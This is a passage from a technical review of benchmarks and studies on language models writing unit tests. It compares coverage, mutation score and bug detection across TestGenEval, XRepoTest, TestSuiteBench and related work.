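| First suite only, no loop | 13 | 68.6% |

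The tests found ten fewer bugs when a list of missed lines replaced the mutants. The difference of four bugs between model-generated and rule-based mutants is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

The researchers also ported AdverTest to Python and ran it on 12 recent GitHub issues. It detected 7 of the bugs at first, and 11 after they added mutants to lines that the tests ran but that had no mutants. They made this change after seeing where the Python version fell short, so a new set of issues would be a fairer test of the change.

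### TestGenEval and MultiFileTest

Most benchmarks for this task report coverage, mutation score or both, though whether high values predict real bug finding is a separate question. Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) built *TestGenEval* from SWE-bench's repositories, matching source files to test files by name and keeping 1,210 pairs from 11 Python projects. In the main task, a model sees a source file and writes a whole test file for it. In the other, it sees part of an existing test file and writes the next test.

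GPT-4o had the best results on the main task, with 35.2% coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. Those figures are now out of date, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. Every test passed in only 7.5% of GPT-4o's suites, compared with 26.8% for Codestral 22B, a much smaller model with a lower mutation score of 14.2%. A long suite has more chances to include a failing test, so requiring every test to pass favours models that write shorter suites.

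Adding one passing test to an existing file was easier than writing a whole file. With five attempts, Codestral produced a passing last test for 74.3% of the files. But these tests raised coverage by at most half a percentage point, mostly because they ran paths that earlier tests had already covered.

*MultiFileTest* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses small projects instead of single files, with 20 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript. Each project has 2 to 15 files that depend on one another and fewer than 1,600 lines, so the whole project fits in the prompt. The model writes tests for all of it in one response. If the test suite won't start, the project scores zero for both coverage and correctness rate, which is the share of tests that pass.

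This makes small mistakes very expensive. One suite used the numerical library NumPy without importing it, and several otherwise sound tests failed. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each suite three times: as the model wrote it, after the model had one chance to repair it from the error messages, and after a person had fixed only mechanical errors such as wrong import paths. The human fixes averaged two to six lines per project and left the assertions alone. The table gives line coverage for two of the newer models:

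| Model and language | As written | After the model's repair | After human repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Python | 76% | 87% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Java | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, Python | 51% | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini, Java | 47% | 47% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, JavaScript | 81% | 85% | 94% |

Correcting a few lines raised GPT-5-mini's Python coverage by 32 points, so its original score is a poor measure of how well it chooses what to test. An agent that runs its tests would see most of these errors, but trying to fix them can lower coverage. OpenAI's o1 fell from 87% coverage in JavaScript to 47% after it tried to repair its own tests, partly because it returned only about half as many.

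### TAM-Eval: creating, repairing and updating tests

Developers spend much of their testing time on tests that already exist. Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues (2026), in *TAM-Eval*, built 1,539 tasks around that work from projects in Python, Java and Go. They made each kind of task by damaging or rewinding a good test file:

- For creation, they emptied the file, removed some of its tests or chose a file that left part of the code uncovered.
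- For repair, they broke the tests. Almost half of these tasks have errors that stop the tests from compiling or running, and nearly a third have tests without assertions.
- For updating, they restored an older version of the test file and left the code as it is now. They kept the task only if the old tests failed or if coverage or mutation score fell by at least 5%.

The model sees the source file and the test file and rewrites the tests, with up to three attempts and error messages in between. Its instructions are the same for all three kinds of task, so it has to work out what is wrong. The score is the improvement over the starting file, in percentage points. GPT-5 did best of the six models overall:

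| Language | Pass rate | Gain in line coverage | Gain in mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 67.8% | 38.8 | 28.1 |
| Java | 29.3% | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Python | 20.4% | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| All | 42.4% | 20.8 | 11.7 |

Almost all of the overall 11.7-point gain in mutation score comes from Go. Bruches and colleagues credit Go's concise syntax and strict typing, though Java is also strictly typed. But agents did better in Python than in Go on the reproduction tests in *Multi-SWT-Bench*. Differences in how the two research groups chose projects and ran the tests are at least as likely to explain these results as the languages are.

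There is another reason to be cautious about the mutation figures. The paper reports an average mutation score of 17.8% for the original test files across all three languages, but a higher average for each language separately, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Every model's mutation score improved less on the updating task than on the other tasks. GPT-5's overall pass rate rose from 30.7% on the first attempt to 42.4% by the third, which also suggests that error messages help. For most models, more than 60% of the unsuccessful outputs failed while running, and few had syntax errors.

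### XRepoTest and its two mutation scores

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) covers Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby, which were mostly missing from other test-writing benchmarks. Its 3,642 functions come from well-known open-source projects, and each is at least ten lines long and returns a value. The model writes a test suite for one function, and the evaluation program runs it inside the original project. A suite passes only if all its tests pass.

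Many suites never run successfully, so the researchers had to decide how to count them in the mutation score. They report it both ways. One version gives a failed suite zero, and the other leaves it out. Suppose two models each write suites for ten functions:

| | Suites that pass | Mutants killed by each passing suite | Score with failures as zero | Score for passing suites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
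| Model A | 8 of 10 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Model B | 2 of 10 | 90% | 18% | 90% |

Whether Model A or Model B ranks higher depends on the scoring method. The Go results show a similar reversal. When only passing suites were scored, Qwen3 8B, a small model, had the highest score of all 14 models, at 92.1%, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.2. But only three of Qwen3 8B's 706 suites passed. When failing suites counted as zero, it scored 0.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 19.6%.

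The score that includes failures is closer to what a developer gets by asking for a test and using whatever works. The score that excludes them measures the strength of the tests worth keeping. Le Quang and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two scores that getting tests to run is the main problem and that the assertions are good once they do. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because suites probably pass more often for easy functions, where good assertions are also easier to write.

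Pass rates were low when the model was given only the function and the outline of its class. The highest in any language was 26.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in PHP. Providing the whole source file usually helped, and raised GPT-5.2's pass rate in Go from 25.8% to 37.7%.

Claude Code, an agent given full access to the projects, was much better at producing tests that pass than the same model answering once. This comparison used a smaller set of functions, both easy and hard, so its percentages aren't comparable with those above. The last two columns show the paper's "invocation rate", which is the share of suites that call the target function directly.

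| Language | Pass rate, one answer | Pass rate, agent | Coverage, one answer | Coverage, agent | Direct calls, one answer | Direct calls, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6% | 98.4% | 54.0% | 69.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Rust | 38.5% | 72.3% | 21.2% | 38.9% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Ruby | 30.0% | 78.6% | 28.8% | 41.2% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| PHP | 48.3% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% | 98.9% | 27.6% |
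| Julia | 45.5% | 72.7% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

Judged by pass rate alone, the agent would appear to improve even when its tests missed the code they were meant to test. In PHP, its tests passed more often but covered much less of that code. Many of its suites tested easier functions nearby. In Julia, the agent always called a function with the right name, but a Julia function can have several versions, and the input's type determines which one runs. One test passed an ordinary queue to a function meant for reversed queues. Julia ran the ordinary version, so the test passed without running any of the target's 13 lines.

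### Combining a model with search: the NLP-library study

EvoSuite's search combines and alters existing tests over many generations and keeps those that reach new code. This works poorly when reaching the code requires inputs that random changes are unlikely to produce. Libraries for natural-language processing (NLP) contain a lot of such code. For example, one method in Stanford's CoreNLP handles phrasal verbs, and a test reaches its main branch only if it supplies a string like `gave_up` along with a tag that marks it as a verb.

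Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models*, combined the two approaches in a tool called LLMSuite. It runs EvoSuite until 20 generations pass without improvement, then asks ChatGPT-4o for tests. LLMSuite translates these tests into EvoSuite's format and adds them to the pool, where the search can alter them. For example, the search can take `gave_up` from a model's test and pair it with the tag for a noun.

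The researchers ran each tool five times on 100 classes from five Java libraries. CodaMosa-J is their Java version of CodaMosa. The figures are medians:

| Tool | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSuite | 68.60% | 63.0% |
| CodaMosa-J | 58.03% | 52.0% |
| EvoSuite | 53.33% | 58.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o alone | 32.64% | 38.26% |

LLMSuite beats EvoSuite by 15 points in branch coverage but only 5 in mutation score. CodaMosa-J covers more branches than EvoSuite but kills fewer mutants. Deljouyi and colleagues attribute LLMSuite's smaller gain in mutation score to its assertions. LLMSuite takes inputs from the model but lets EvoSuite write the checks, so it loses the model's assertions, such as the one that `gave_up` should become `give_up`. This explanation is plausible because mutation score, unlike coverage, depends on the assertions. However, the researchers didn't test a version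 that keeps the model's assertions, which would show whether the explanation is right.

The medians also don't show how often the tools tie. LLMSuite had clearly higher branch coverage than EvoSuite in 36 classes and clearly lower coverage in 2. In the other 62, five runs weren't enough to tell which tool had higher coverage.

### Predicting a test's value without running it

Mutation testing is slow because the suite has to run again for every mutant. This is a serious obstacle to scoring thousands of candidate tests, for example to train a model. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to score a new test without running it. Given the source file, the existing tests and the new test, the model predicts whether the suite will run correctly with the new test, whether coverage will rise, and whether the suite will kill more mutants.

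The dataset has 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, with answers that came from running the tests. The best version, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69, up from 0.59 before fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5 when both answers are equally common. On new projects with tests from other models, the average F1 score was about 0.58, or 0.62 for a version trained to predict the size of each gain.

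A larger, 22-billion-parameter version judged all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running everything took several days.

Bruches and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual shares of useful tests, meaning those that run correctly and improve coverage or mutation score. For GPT-5's tests, RM-RF predicted 33% and the true figure was 36%, which looks excellent until the languages are separated:

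| GPT-5's tests | Useful when run | Predicted useful |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
| Python | 19% | 28% |
| All | 36% | 33% |

RM-RF's predictions were much too low for Go and too high for Java, and the errors nearly cancelled out. The predictions can also hide large differences between models. In Go, RM-RF predicted that 41% of the tests from each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be useful, but only 17% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests were.

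RM-RF could still help decide which of many candidate tests to run first. It is a poor substitute for running them, especially since missing dependencies are a common reason generated tests fail and are among the errors it detects least reliably.

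## Whether coverage and mutation score predict bug finding

Benchmarks such as TestGenEval report coverage and mutation score because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. The scores are a good substitute only if test suites that score well also catch more real bugs. Researchers debated whether this was true of developers' tests long before language models wrote tests, and much of the debate was about suite size.

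### The argument over suite size

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They made the suites in batches of 1,000, with every suite in a batch the same size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

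Across test suites of all sizes, coverage and mutation score rose together. For Joda Time, a date and time library, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures rank the suites identically. Among suites with the same number of tests, it fell to about zero. A suite of 1,000 tests runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of 10, so size alone can produce a correlation. The drop was smaller for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, where the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage remained informative.

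That study used mutants in place of real bugs, and researchers disagreed about whether mutants are a fair substitute. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real Java bugs and found that killing mutants correlates with detecting real bugs, independently of coverage, but it did not hold suite size fixed. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) held it fixed for 231 of those bugs and 68 bugs in C programs, using tests from developers and from tools such as EvoSuite. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection was mostly 0.35 to 0.75 when suite size varied and about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

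Mutation score was still useful for picking good suites. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. For 40% of the Java bugs, the top suites were not significantly better.

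Holmes later argued with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, that holding suite size fixed can itself lower the correlation with bug detection. A suite either detects a particular bug or doesn't, so if nearly every suite of a given size detects it, there is almost no variation in detection for mutation score to predict.

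For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect the bug. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool leaves out each of those 23 tests with a probability of about 0.9, so it detects the bug with a probability of about 1 − 0.9²³ = 0.91. At that detection rate, even a perfect relationship between mutation score and bug detection would give a correlation of only about 0.56. The observed correlation fell from 0.45 for suites with 5% of the pool to 0.12 for suites with 20%, although the bug, the mutants and the test pool were the same. For another bug, which only one test in the pool detects, the correlation was higher when suite size was fixed (0.57 to 0.70) than when it varied (0.39). If suite size explained the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this bug too.

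This objection weakens the 2018 result more than the 2014 one, because in 2014 Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants killed rather than a yes-or-no outcome. Chen and colleagues also object that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random, which applies to both studies. In their experiment, they selected developers' tests one at a time, keeping each test that covered new code or, in a separate run, killed a new mutant. Tests selected either way detected more of the 231 Java bugs than the same number of tests chosen at random. Selecting by coverage did at least as well as selecting by mutants until no remaining test covered new code, and after that mutants were still useful for choosing tests.

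### The 2026 replication with generated tests

Zhao and colleagues revisited the 2014 and 2018 studies with tests written by language models. They chose 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a buggy and a fixed version. They used 11 models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. For each method, the model in each setting wrote one suite from the fixed version and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method and some surrounding code, such as fields and constructors. A suite detects the bug if it contains a fail-to-pass test.

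For suites written from the fixed code, the correlation with bug detection depends heavily on what is being compared:

| View | What each data point is | Branch coverage | Raw mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one model | One model's suites for 100 randomly chosen methods | typically below 0.2 | below 0.4 |
| Pooled | The same, with all models together | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Between models | One model setting's average over its suites | 0.861 | 0.863 |

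For each model, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of its suites and compared their average coverage with the share of bugs they detected. Each model has only one suite per method, so the draws differ only in which methods they include. The correlation was weak, which means that a model is not much more likely to catch a bug in a method that it covers well. This makes sense because some bugs appear with almost any input, while others appear only when a rare input reaches a line that every test runs.

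In the between-model view, all the models are tested on the same methods, so easy and hard bugs affect them about equally. Suppose one model averages 70% coverage and catches 40% of the bugs, while another averages 80% and catches 50%. The averages rise together even if each model catches bugs in its poorly covered methods just as often as in its well-covered ones. A model whose tests reach more branches probably also writes better inputs and assertions, so higher coverage can indicate which model catches more bugs without being the reason it does. The pooled view mixes variation between models with variation between methods, and its correlations fall between those of the other two views.

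Suite size doesn't explain the between-model result. When Zhao and colleagues kept only 3, 5 or 10 random tests from each suite, the correlation for branch coverage was 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86. They suggest that size matters less here because a model writes roughly as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas in the earlier studies the researchers chose the number.

The choice of measure matters more. Statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, had a between-model correlation of 0.617 with bug finding, well below the figure for branch coverage. The different kinds of coverage are therefore not interchangeable for these suites, although Inozemtseva and Holmes had found them almost so in earlier work. The raw mutation score is the share of all mutants in the method that the suite kills, while the normalised score counts only mutants on code that the suite runs. The normalised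 score had a correlation of 0.493, which was not statistically significant, so much of the raw score's predictive value may come from reaching the code. Raw mutation score and branch coverage also correlate at 0.821, so a slow mutation run may add little when the aim is only to rank models.

The between-model comparison has only 13 data points, and two models account for two points each. Even if the 13 were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.861 correlation would run from about 0.59 to 0.96. The study also covers only Java and one prompt design, and none of the models worked as an agent or could run its tests.

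### How averaging can reverse a ranking

The correlations above use average aggregation, which computes a score for each method and then takes the mean. Accumulated aggregation adds up all the covered branches and divides by all the branches. The two can rank models differently. Suppose two models write tests for three methods in the bus company's software:

| Method | Branch outcomes | Covered by Model A | Covered by Model B |
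|---|---|---|---|
| `fare` | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 (50%) |
| `refund` | 8 | 8 (100%) | 4 (50%) |
| `timetable` | 90 | 45 (50%) | 72 (80%) |
| Average | | 83% | 60% |
| Accumulated | 100 | 55% | 77% |

Model A has the higher average and Model B has the higher accumulated score, because `timetable` contains 90 of the 100 branch outcomes. If each method has one bug, the share of bugs detected weights all three methods equally, as the average does.

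Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that with accumulated aggregation, the between-model correlation with bug detection fell from 0.861 to 0.542 for branch coverage, from 0.863 to 0.622 for raw mutation score, and from 0.493 to about zero for normalised mutation score. A benchmark that reports one coverage figure for a whole project usually reports accumulated coverage, which was the weaker predictor of bug detection in these results.

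### When the code already contains the bug

For suites written from the buggy code, Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between coverage and bug detection in all three views. One reason is that a model can mistake the bug for intended behaviour. Their example is `StringUtils.equals`, a method in the Apache Commons Lang library that should return true when two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if they are stored as different Java types, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. The buggy version calls `String`'s own comparison method, which returns false for anything that isn't a `String`.

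The same model, with the same prompt design, wrote opposite assertions for the two versions:

```java
// From the fixed code
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// From the buggy code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both tests run the same lines of the buggy code, so they get the same coverage. But the `assertTrue` test exposes the bug, while the `assertFalse` test would fail if somebody fixed the bug.

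Mutation testing can't separate the two tests either, because it has to leave out the `assertTrue` test, which already fails on the buggy code. The `assertFalse` test would stay, and it would get credit for killing a mutant that returns true for this input, even though true is the right answer.

Tests like this can remain in a project for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests from their experiment through each project's later changes, and 83% to 91% still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them, partly because the experiment included only faults that those tests had missed at the start. The generated tests had to pass and cover the changed lines to be accepted, so they would appear as an improvement in a coverage report.

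*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often tests trigger a bug and how often they detect it. A test triggers a bug if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's, and detects it if an assertion also rejects the faulty output. On the faulty ticket machine, `assert fare(6) == 0` triggers the bug without detecting it.

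Five models wrote the faulty programs, and models also wrote the tests. From this pool of tests, the researchers assembled suites that matched the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the bugs respectively, but detected only about 1% to 2%. When a model wrote the assertions from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by about 6.6% on average.

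These rates are far lower than they would be for ordinary bugs. Hamidi and colleagues began with 73,785 faulty programs, removed 43,272 whose bugs almost any test would reveal, and kept only the hardest bug for each task, which left 6,066. The gap between the triggering and detection rates is more informative than either rate, because it shows that for these bugs, even a suite that ran an input that triggered the bug usually had the wrong expected result.

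### What generated tests leave unchecked

A test suite can run most of the code but check much less of it, even when the code is correct. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests written by coding agents, cites earlier work that found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that mature test suites executed and the share they checked.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of behaviour generated tests tend to miss. Four models, using four prompting strategies, wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions, and the researchers scored the 10,329 files that ran successfully.

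For each function, a program derived a list of "obligations" from the source code: inputs the tests should try, paths they should exercise and results they should check. For a Java version of `fare`, the comparison `age < 6` would create obligations to test below, at and above six. Because the parameter is a number, the list would also include zero and a negative value. Tests at ages 5 and 40 give full branch coverage but meet only two of the five obligations.

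Shi and colleagues scored the paths and results by planting a specific fault for each obligation. For example, they emptied a `catch` block, the code that handles an error, and checked whether an assertion failed.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trying both true and false for a Boolean input | about 93% |
| Trying an empty string or collection | 38.8% |
| Trying `null` | 34.8% |
| Trying a negative number | 23.8% |
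| Checking the `default` case of a `switch` statement | 31.2% |
| Checking a `catch` block | 10.0% |
| Checking a return value that the test reaches | 84.2% |
| Checking the type of an exception that the test reaches | 62.5% |

Models mostly tested ordinary inputs and normal outcomes. Branch coverage doesn't reveal some of the resulting gaps. If a condition is `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()`, an empty string makes it true and a non-empty string makes it false, so two tests cover both branches without trying `null`. A coverage report would reveal other gaps, such as a `catch` block that no test reaches.

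Mutation scores also have gaps, because they count only the mutants a tool generates. PIT, the Java tool in this study, generated mutants for just 1.4% of the statements that explicitly throw an exception. A suite could therefore get a high PIT score without checking any of the other 98.6%.

Shi and colleagues counted missing checks rather than escaped bugs, so their study doesn't measure how many real bugs get past suites with high scores. Some of the missing checks may not matter. For example, a bus company has little reason to test a negative age if its machines can't accept one. The program also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so it may have missed some inputs that the tests did use.

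The gaps also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.4 tried `null` in 33% of the applicable cases when it wrote tests directly, and in 66% when it first planned which behaviour to test. The omission therefore looks more like default behaviour than a limit on what the model can do.

### What a coverage figure can tell a reader

Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. A test can't catch a bug in code it never runs, so a list of missed lines shows where a suite can't find bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend coverage for this purpose but advise against using it as a target.

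Coverage is most useful for comparing models that wrote tests for the same correct code from the same prompt. If one model has clearly higher branch coverage, averaged over many methods, its tests will probably also catch more of the bugs that later changes introduce. A difference of a point or two is too small to show this. Coverage can also be a poor guide to bug finding when comparing different kinds of tools, as it was for EvoSuite in the AdverTest experiment.

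Covering 90% of a method doesn't mean that a test suite has a 90% chance of catching a bug there, or even that it is better than a suite that covers 80%. Nor is high coverage evidence that the current code is correct, because a test can run buggy code and assert that the resulting behaviour is right.

It is less clear whether deliberately raising coverage helps a tool find bugs. Zhao and colleagues gave their models no coverage feedback and left open whether techniques that improve the score also find more bugs. In the AdverTest experiment on 50 bugs, giving the model a list of missed lines raised coverage but improved bug finding much less than giving it the surviving mutants did.

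## Writing test suites from a specification alone

The developers of a new program may have only a specification, a written description of what the program must do. They have no existing code whose behaviour a regression-test tool could record, and no bug report on which to base a reproduction test. Agents now build whole applications from specifications, and someone has to check whether those applications are correct.

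Suppose the bus company has published its prices, but nobody has programmed the ticket machine yet. An agent can write `fare(5) == 0` and `fare(6) == 3` from the price list alone, and those tests can check the program once it exists. Because the agent hasn't seen any code, it can't copy the code's mistakes into its assertions, as models did with `StringUtils.equals`. But it has to think of every input itself, without branches in the code to suggest cases or a coverage report to list the lines it missed.

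### How TestSuiteBench works

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures how well agents write test suites from a specification alone. It covers 165 open-source command-line applications, which are programs that people run by typing commands, ranging from small utilities to the SQLite database. The agent receives a specification and has up to six hours to write a test suite, with no internet access and no copy of the program.

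The programs and most of the raw material for the tests come from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program after trying out a working copy. Each program has a reference test suite, averaging 944 test functions. Developers' documentation is often too brief to build a program from, so Egashira and colleagues had a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, write a specification for each program from its reference tests. Each specification has 10 to 50 numbered sections describing the behaviour that the tests check.

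A specification written this way can still leave out something that a test requires. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audited 98 tasks from another coding benchmark and found that 25 had a test relying on a name or file path nobody could infer from the task description. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem.

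Egashira and colleagues looked for such gaps through trial runs in which agents wrote a program and a test suite from each draft specification. Another agent then examined the reference tests that the trial program failed, the trial tests that the original program failed, and the mutants that survived. If it traced any of these to something missing or misleading in the specification, the specification had to be revised.

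The mutants, about 74 per application, also start from the reference tests. A program links each section of the specification to the tests that check it and picks target tests from across the document, preferring tests that concern few sections. For each target, an agent changes the original source code to make that test fail while all the others still pass. Mutants that miss their target or break other tests go back for repair. Of the final mutants, 73% make exactly one reference test fail. On average, a mutant also fails 0.2% of the other tests, or about two in a suite of 944.

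Mutants this narrow can easily become artificial. One target test for hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of host names, adds three domains. An early mutant failed only if the domains had exactly the names in that test, so another test suite could have caught it only by luck. Egashira and colleagues therefore told the agent to change the program's logic and not to copy values from the test. The resulting mutant keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

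Before scoring a suite, the evaluation runs it three times on the correct program and removes the tests that fail. Otherwise, an agent could kill every mutant with `assert False`, and a wrong test such as `fare(5) == 1` would count as killing most mutants without detecting anything. The validity rate is the share of tests that pass on the correct program, and the mutation score counts only the mutants that those valid tests kill. Agents are told about this rule in advance and advised to write many small tests, since one wrong assertion in a big test discards all the other assertions in it.

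### The scores

Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, at the default level of reasoning effort:

| Model | Scaffold | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | below 40% |

Claude Opus 5's mutation score was five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but running it cost almost five times as much per application ($10.56 versus $2.18).

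On average across agents, 88% of the tests are valid. For Claude Opus 5, the figure is 96.1%, but Opus writes about as many tests as the reference suites contain, so the remaining 3.9% would be around 37 wrong tests per application. A developer with a new program and 37 failing tests would have to work out whether the program or the test is wrong in each case. SWT-Bench would reject a submission that contained even one wrong test.

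Agents other than Opus usually write smaller test suites than the reference suites, and mutation scores tend to be higher when an agent's suite is closer in size to the reference suite. Size can't fully explain the scores, though, because Opus's suites match the reference suites in size and still miss almost half of the mutants.

An agent without the program can write a rough version and try its tests on that. Opus attempted this for 149 of the 165 applications, and for 33 it also made its own mutants. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted a program for 102 applications, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for only 4 and made no mutants. Gemini and Sol nevertheless have nearly the same mutation score, so writing a rough program probably doesn't explain Opus's higher score.

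Nobody has published scores for models newer than GPT-6 Astra, and the figures may soon be out of date, since Astra scores 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a few months earlier. *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, an experiment on the software blog danluu, gives some idea of what changed. Agents had to implement the Zstandard compression format from its published standard. When told to test their work with large numbers of generated inputs, Sol produced random data that mostly exercised the same code repeatedly, while Astra produced structured inputs that found real bugs. Astra's programs also passed all the hidden tests in over 99% of runs at medium effort, compared with about 63% for Sol. Because almost every Astra run was perfect, the experiment couldn't show whether better testing caused the improvement.

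### The mutant that ignores a second file

ast-grep is a tool that searches source code by its structure. Its specification says that the `run` command accepts several files. In one mutant, the command searches the first file and ignores the second, so a user who asks it to search `a.js` and `b.js` gets only the matches from `a.js`.

A test can catch this only if it supplies two files and checks for a match in the second. Opus wrote such a test. Sol always tested `run` with one file, so all its tests passed on the mutant, even though the specification was clear and Sol had evidently understood what the command does. Egashira and colleagues often saw this pattern, where suites test the main function but leave out combinations of inputs and edge cases.

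A mutant of cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters, shows the same gap on a smaller scale. The mutant quits when the user chooses the option that makes all characters bold. Opus caught this by starting the program with that option. Sol missed it because its closest test used the option that makes only some characters bold.

Another ast-grep mutant survived Opus's suite for a different reason. ast-grep can generate completion scripts, which let a command shell finish half-typed commands, and the mutant produces a Zsh script when the user asks for an Elvish one. Opus's test used the right input, a request for an Elvish script, but its oracle was too weak. It checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, which is also true of the Zsh script.

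### Is the expected result the hard part?

An agent may avoid testing behavior it is unsure about. Egashira and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program along with the specification, so that it could look up the right output for any input. Sol's validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol's suites seem to fall short in their choice of inputs, which the program doesn't provide. The researchers ran this comparison with only one model, and a model that is worse at predicting correct outputs might gain more.

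Results from a much smaller benchmark, *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026), fit this reading. *RESTestBench* gave ten models one requirement at a time and asked for one test of it. The 106 requirements describe three web services, and each of the 228 mutants was designed by hand to break a particular requirement. Each requirement has a precise version, which spells out the steps and expected results, and a vague version, which gives only the aim.

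With the precise wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 killed 92% of the mutants without ever contacting the service. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, killed 55.5% in TestSuiteBench, where it had to decide for itself which situations to test. The programs and mutants differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a gap this large if choosing the situations is the harder part.

With the vague descriptions, the strongest models killed only about half of the mutants. Models did much better when they could run their tests on the correct service and revise them, and GPT-5 Nano's score rose 29 points to 80%. So a working program is useful when the description doesn't specify the expected result, but adds little when the description is precise, as in TestSuiteBench.

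When software is new, the only program available to run tests against is the one being tested. When Kogler and colleagues had the models revise their tests against a service that contained a fault, every model's tests became weaker. With precise requirements, four of the ten models would have written better tests without running the service, probably because they adjusted their assertions to match the fault.

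Real specifications are often closer to the vague wording. Egashira and colleagues picked 30 applications with extensive official documentation and gave Sol that documentation instead of their own specification. Its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and it wrote 40% fewer tests. Part of the drop is unavoidable because the mutants break rules from the detailed specification, and the documentation may not mention all of them. Even so, the scores in the table come from favourable conditions.

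Higher reasoning effort improves the scores. Combining agents helps only a little: the suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini together kill 59% of all 12,130 mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone. (Opus's 54% and 55.5% differ because the first counts every mutant equally and the second appears to be an average over applications.) If the three agents missed mutants independently, their combined suites would kill about 82%. They overlook many of the same mutants, so a second agent catches little of what the first one misses.

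### Building and verifying

Egashira and colleagues also had the agents write programs from the same specifications. These programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average, and the best agent's passed 92.7%. The researchers conclude from the contrast with the mutation scores that agents can build software they cannot verify.

Some gap between the two percentages is natural because they measure different things. Code often handles cases its author never considered, while a test suite checks only the cases someone put in it. For example, a programmer who writes a loop over a list of files has handled the second file without thinking about it, but a tester has to think of that file and include it in a test. Skilled people would probably show a gap too, but its size is unknown because no human testers have worked from these specifications under the same conditions.

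The reference suites can't serve as a human baseline. Agents largely built them, and they kill nearly every mutant because the benchmark's designers made each mutant to fail a reference test. If the designers had started from Opus's tests instead, Opus would have scored close to 100%, and the reference suites might have missed many of the mutants. The mutation score therefore partly measures how closely an agent's choice of what to test matches the reference suite. In the benchmark's defence, every mutant breaks a rule stated in the specification, which the agents were told to cover thoroughly.

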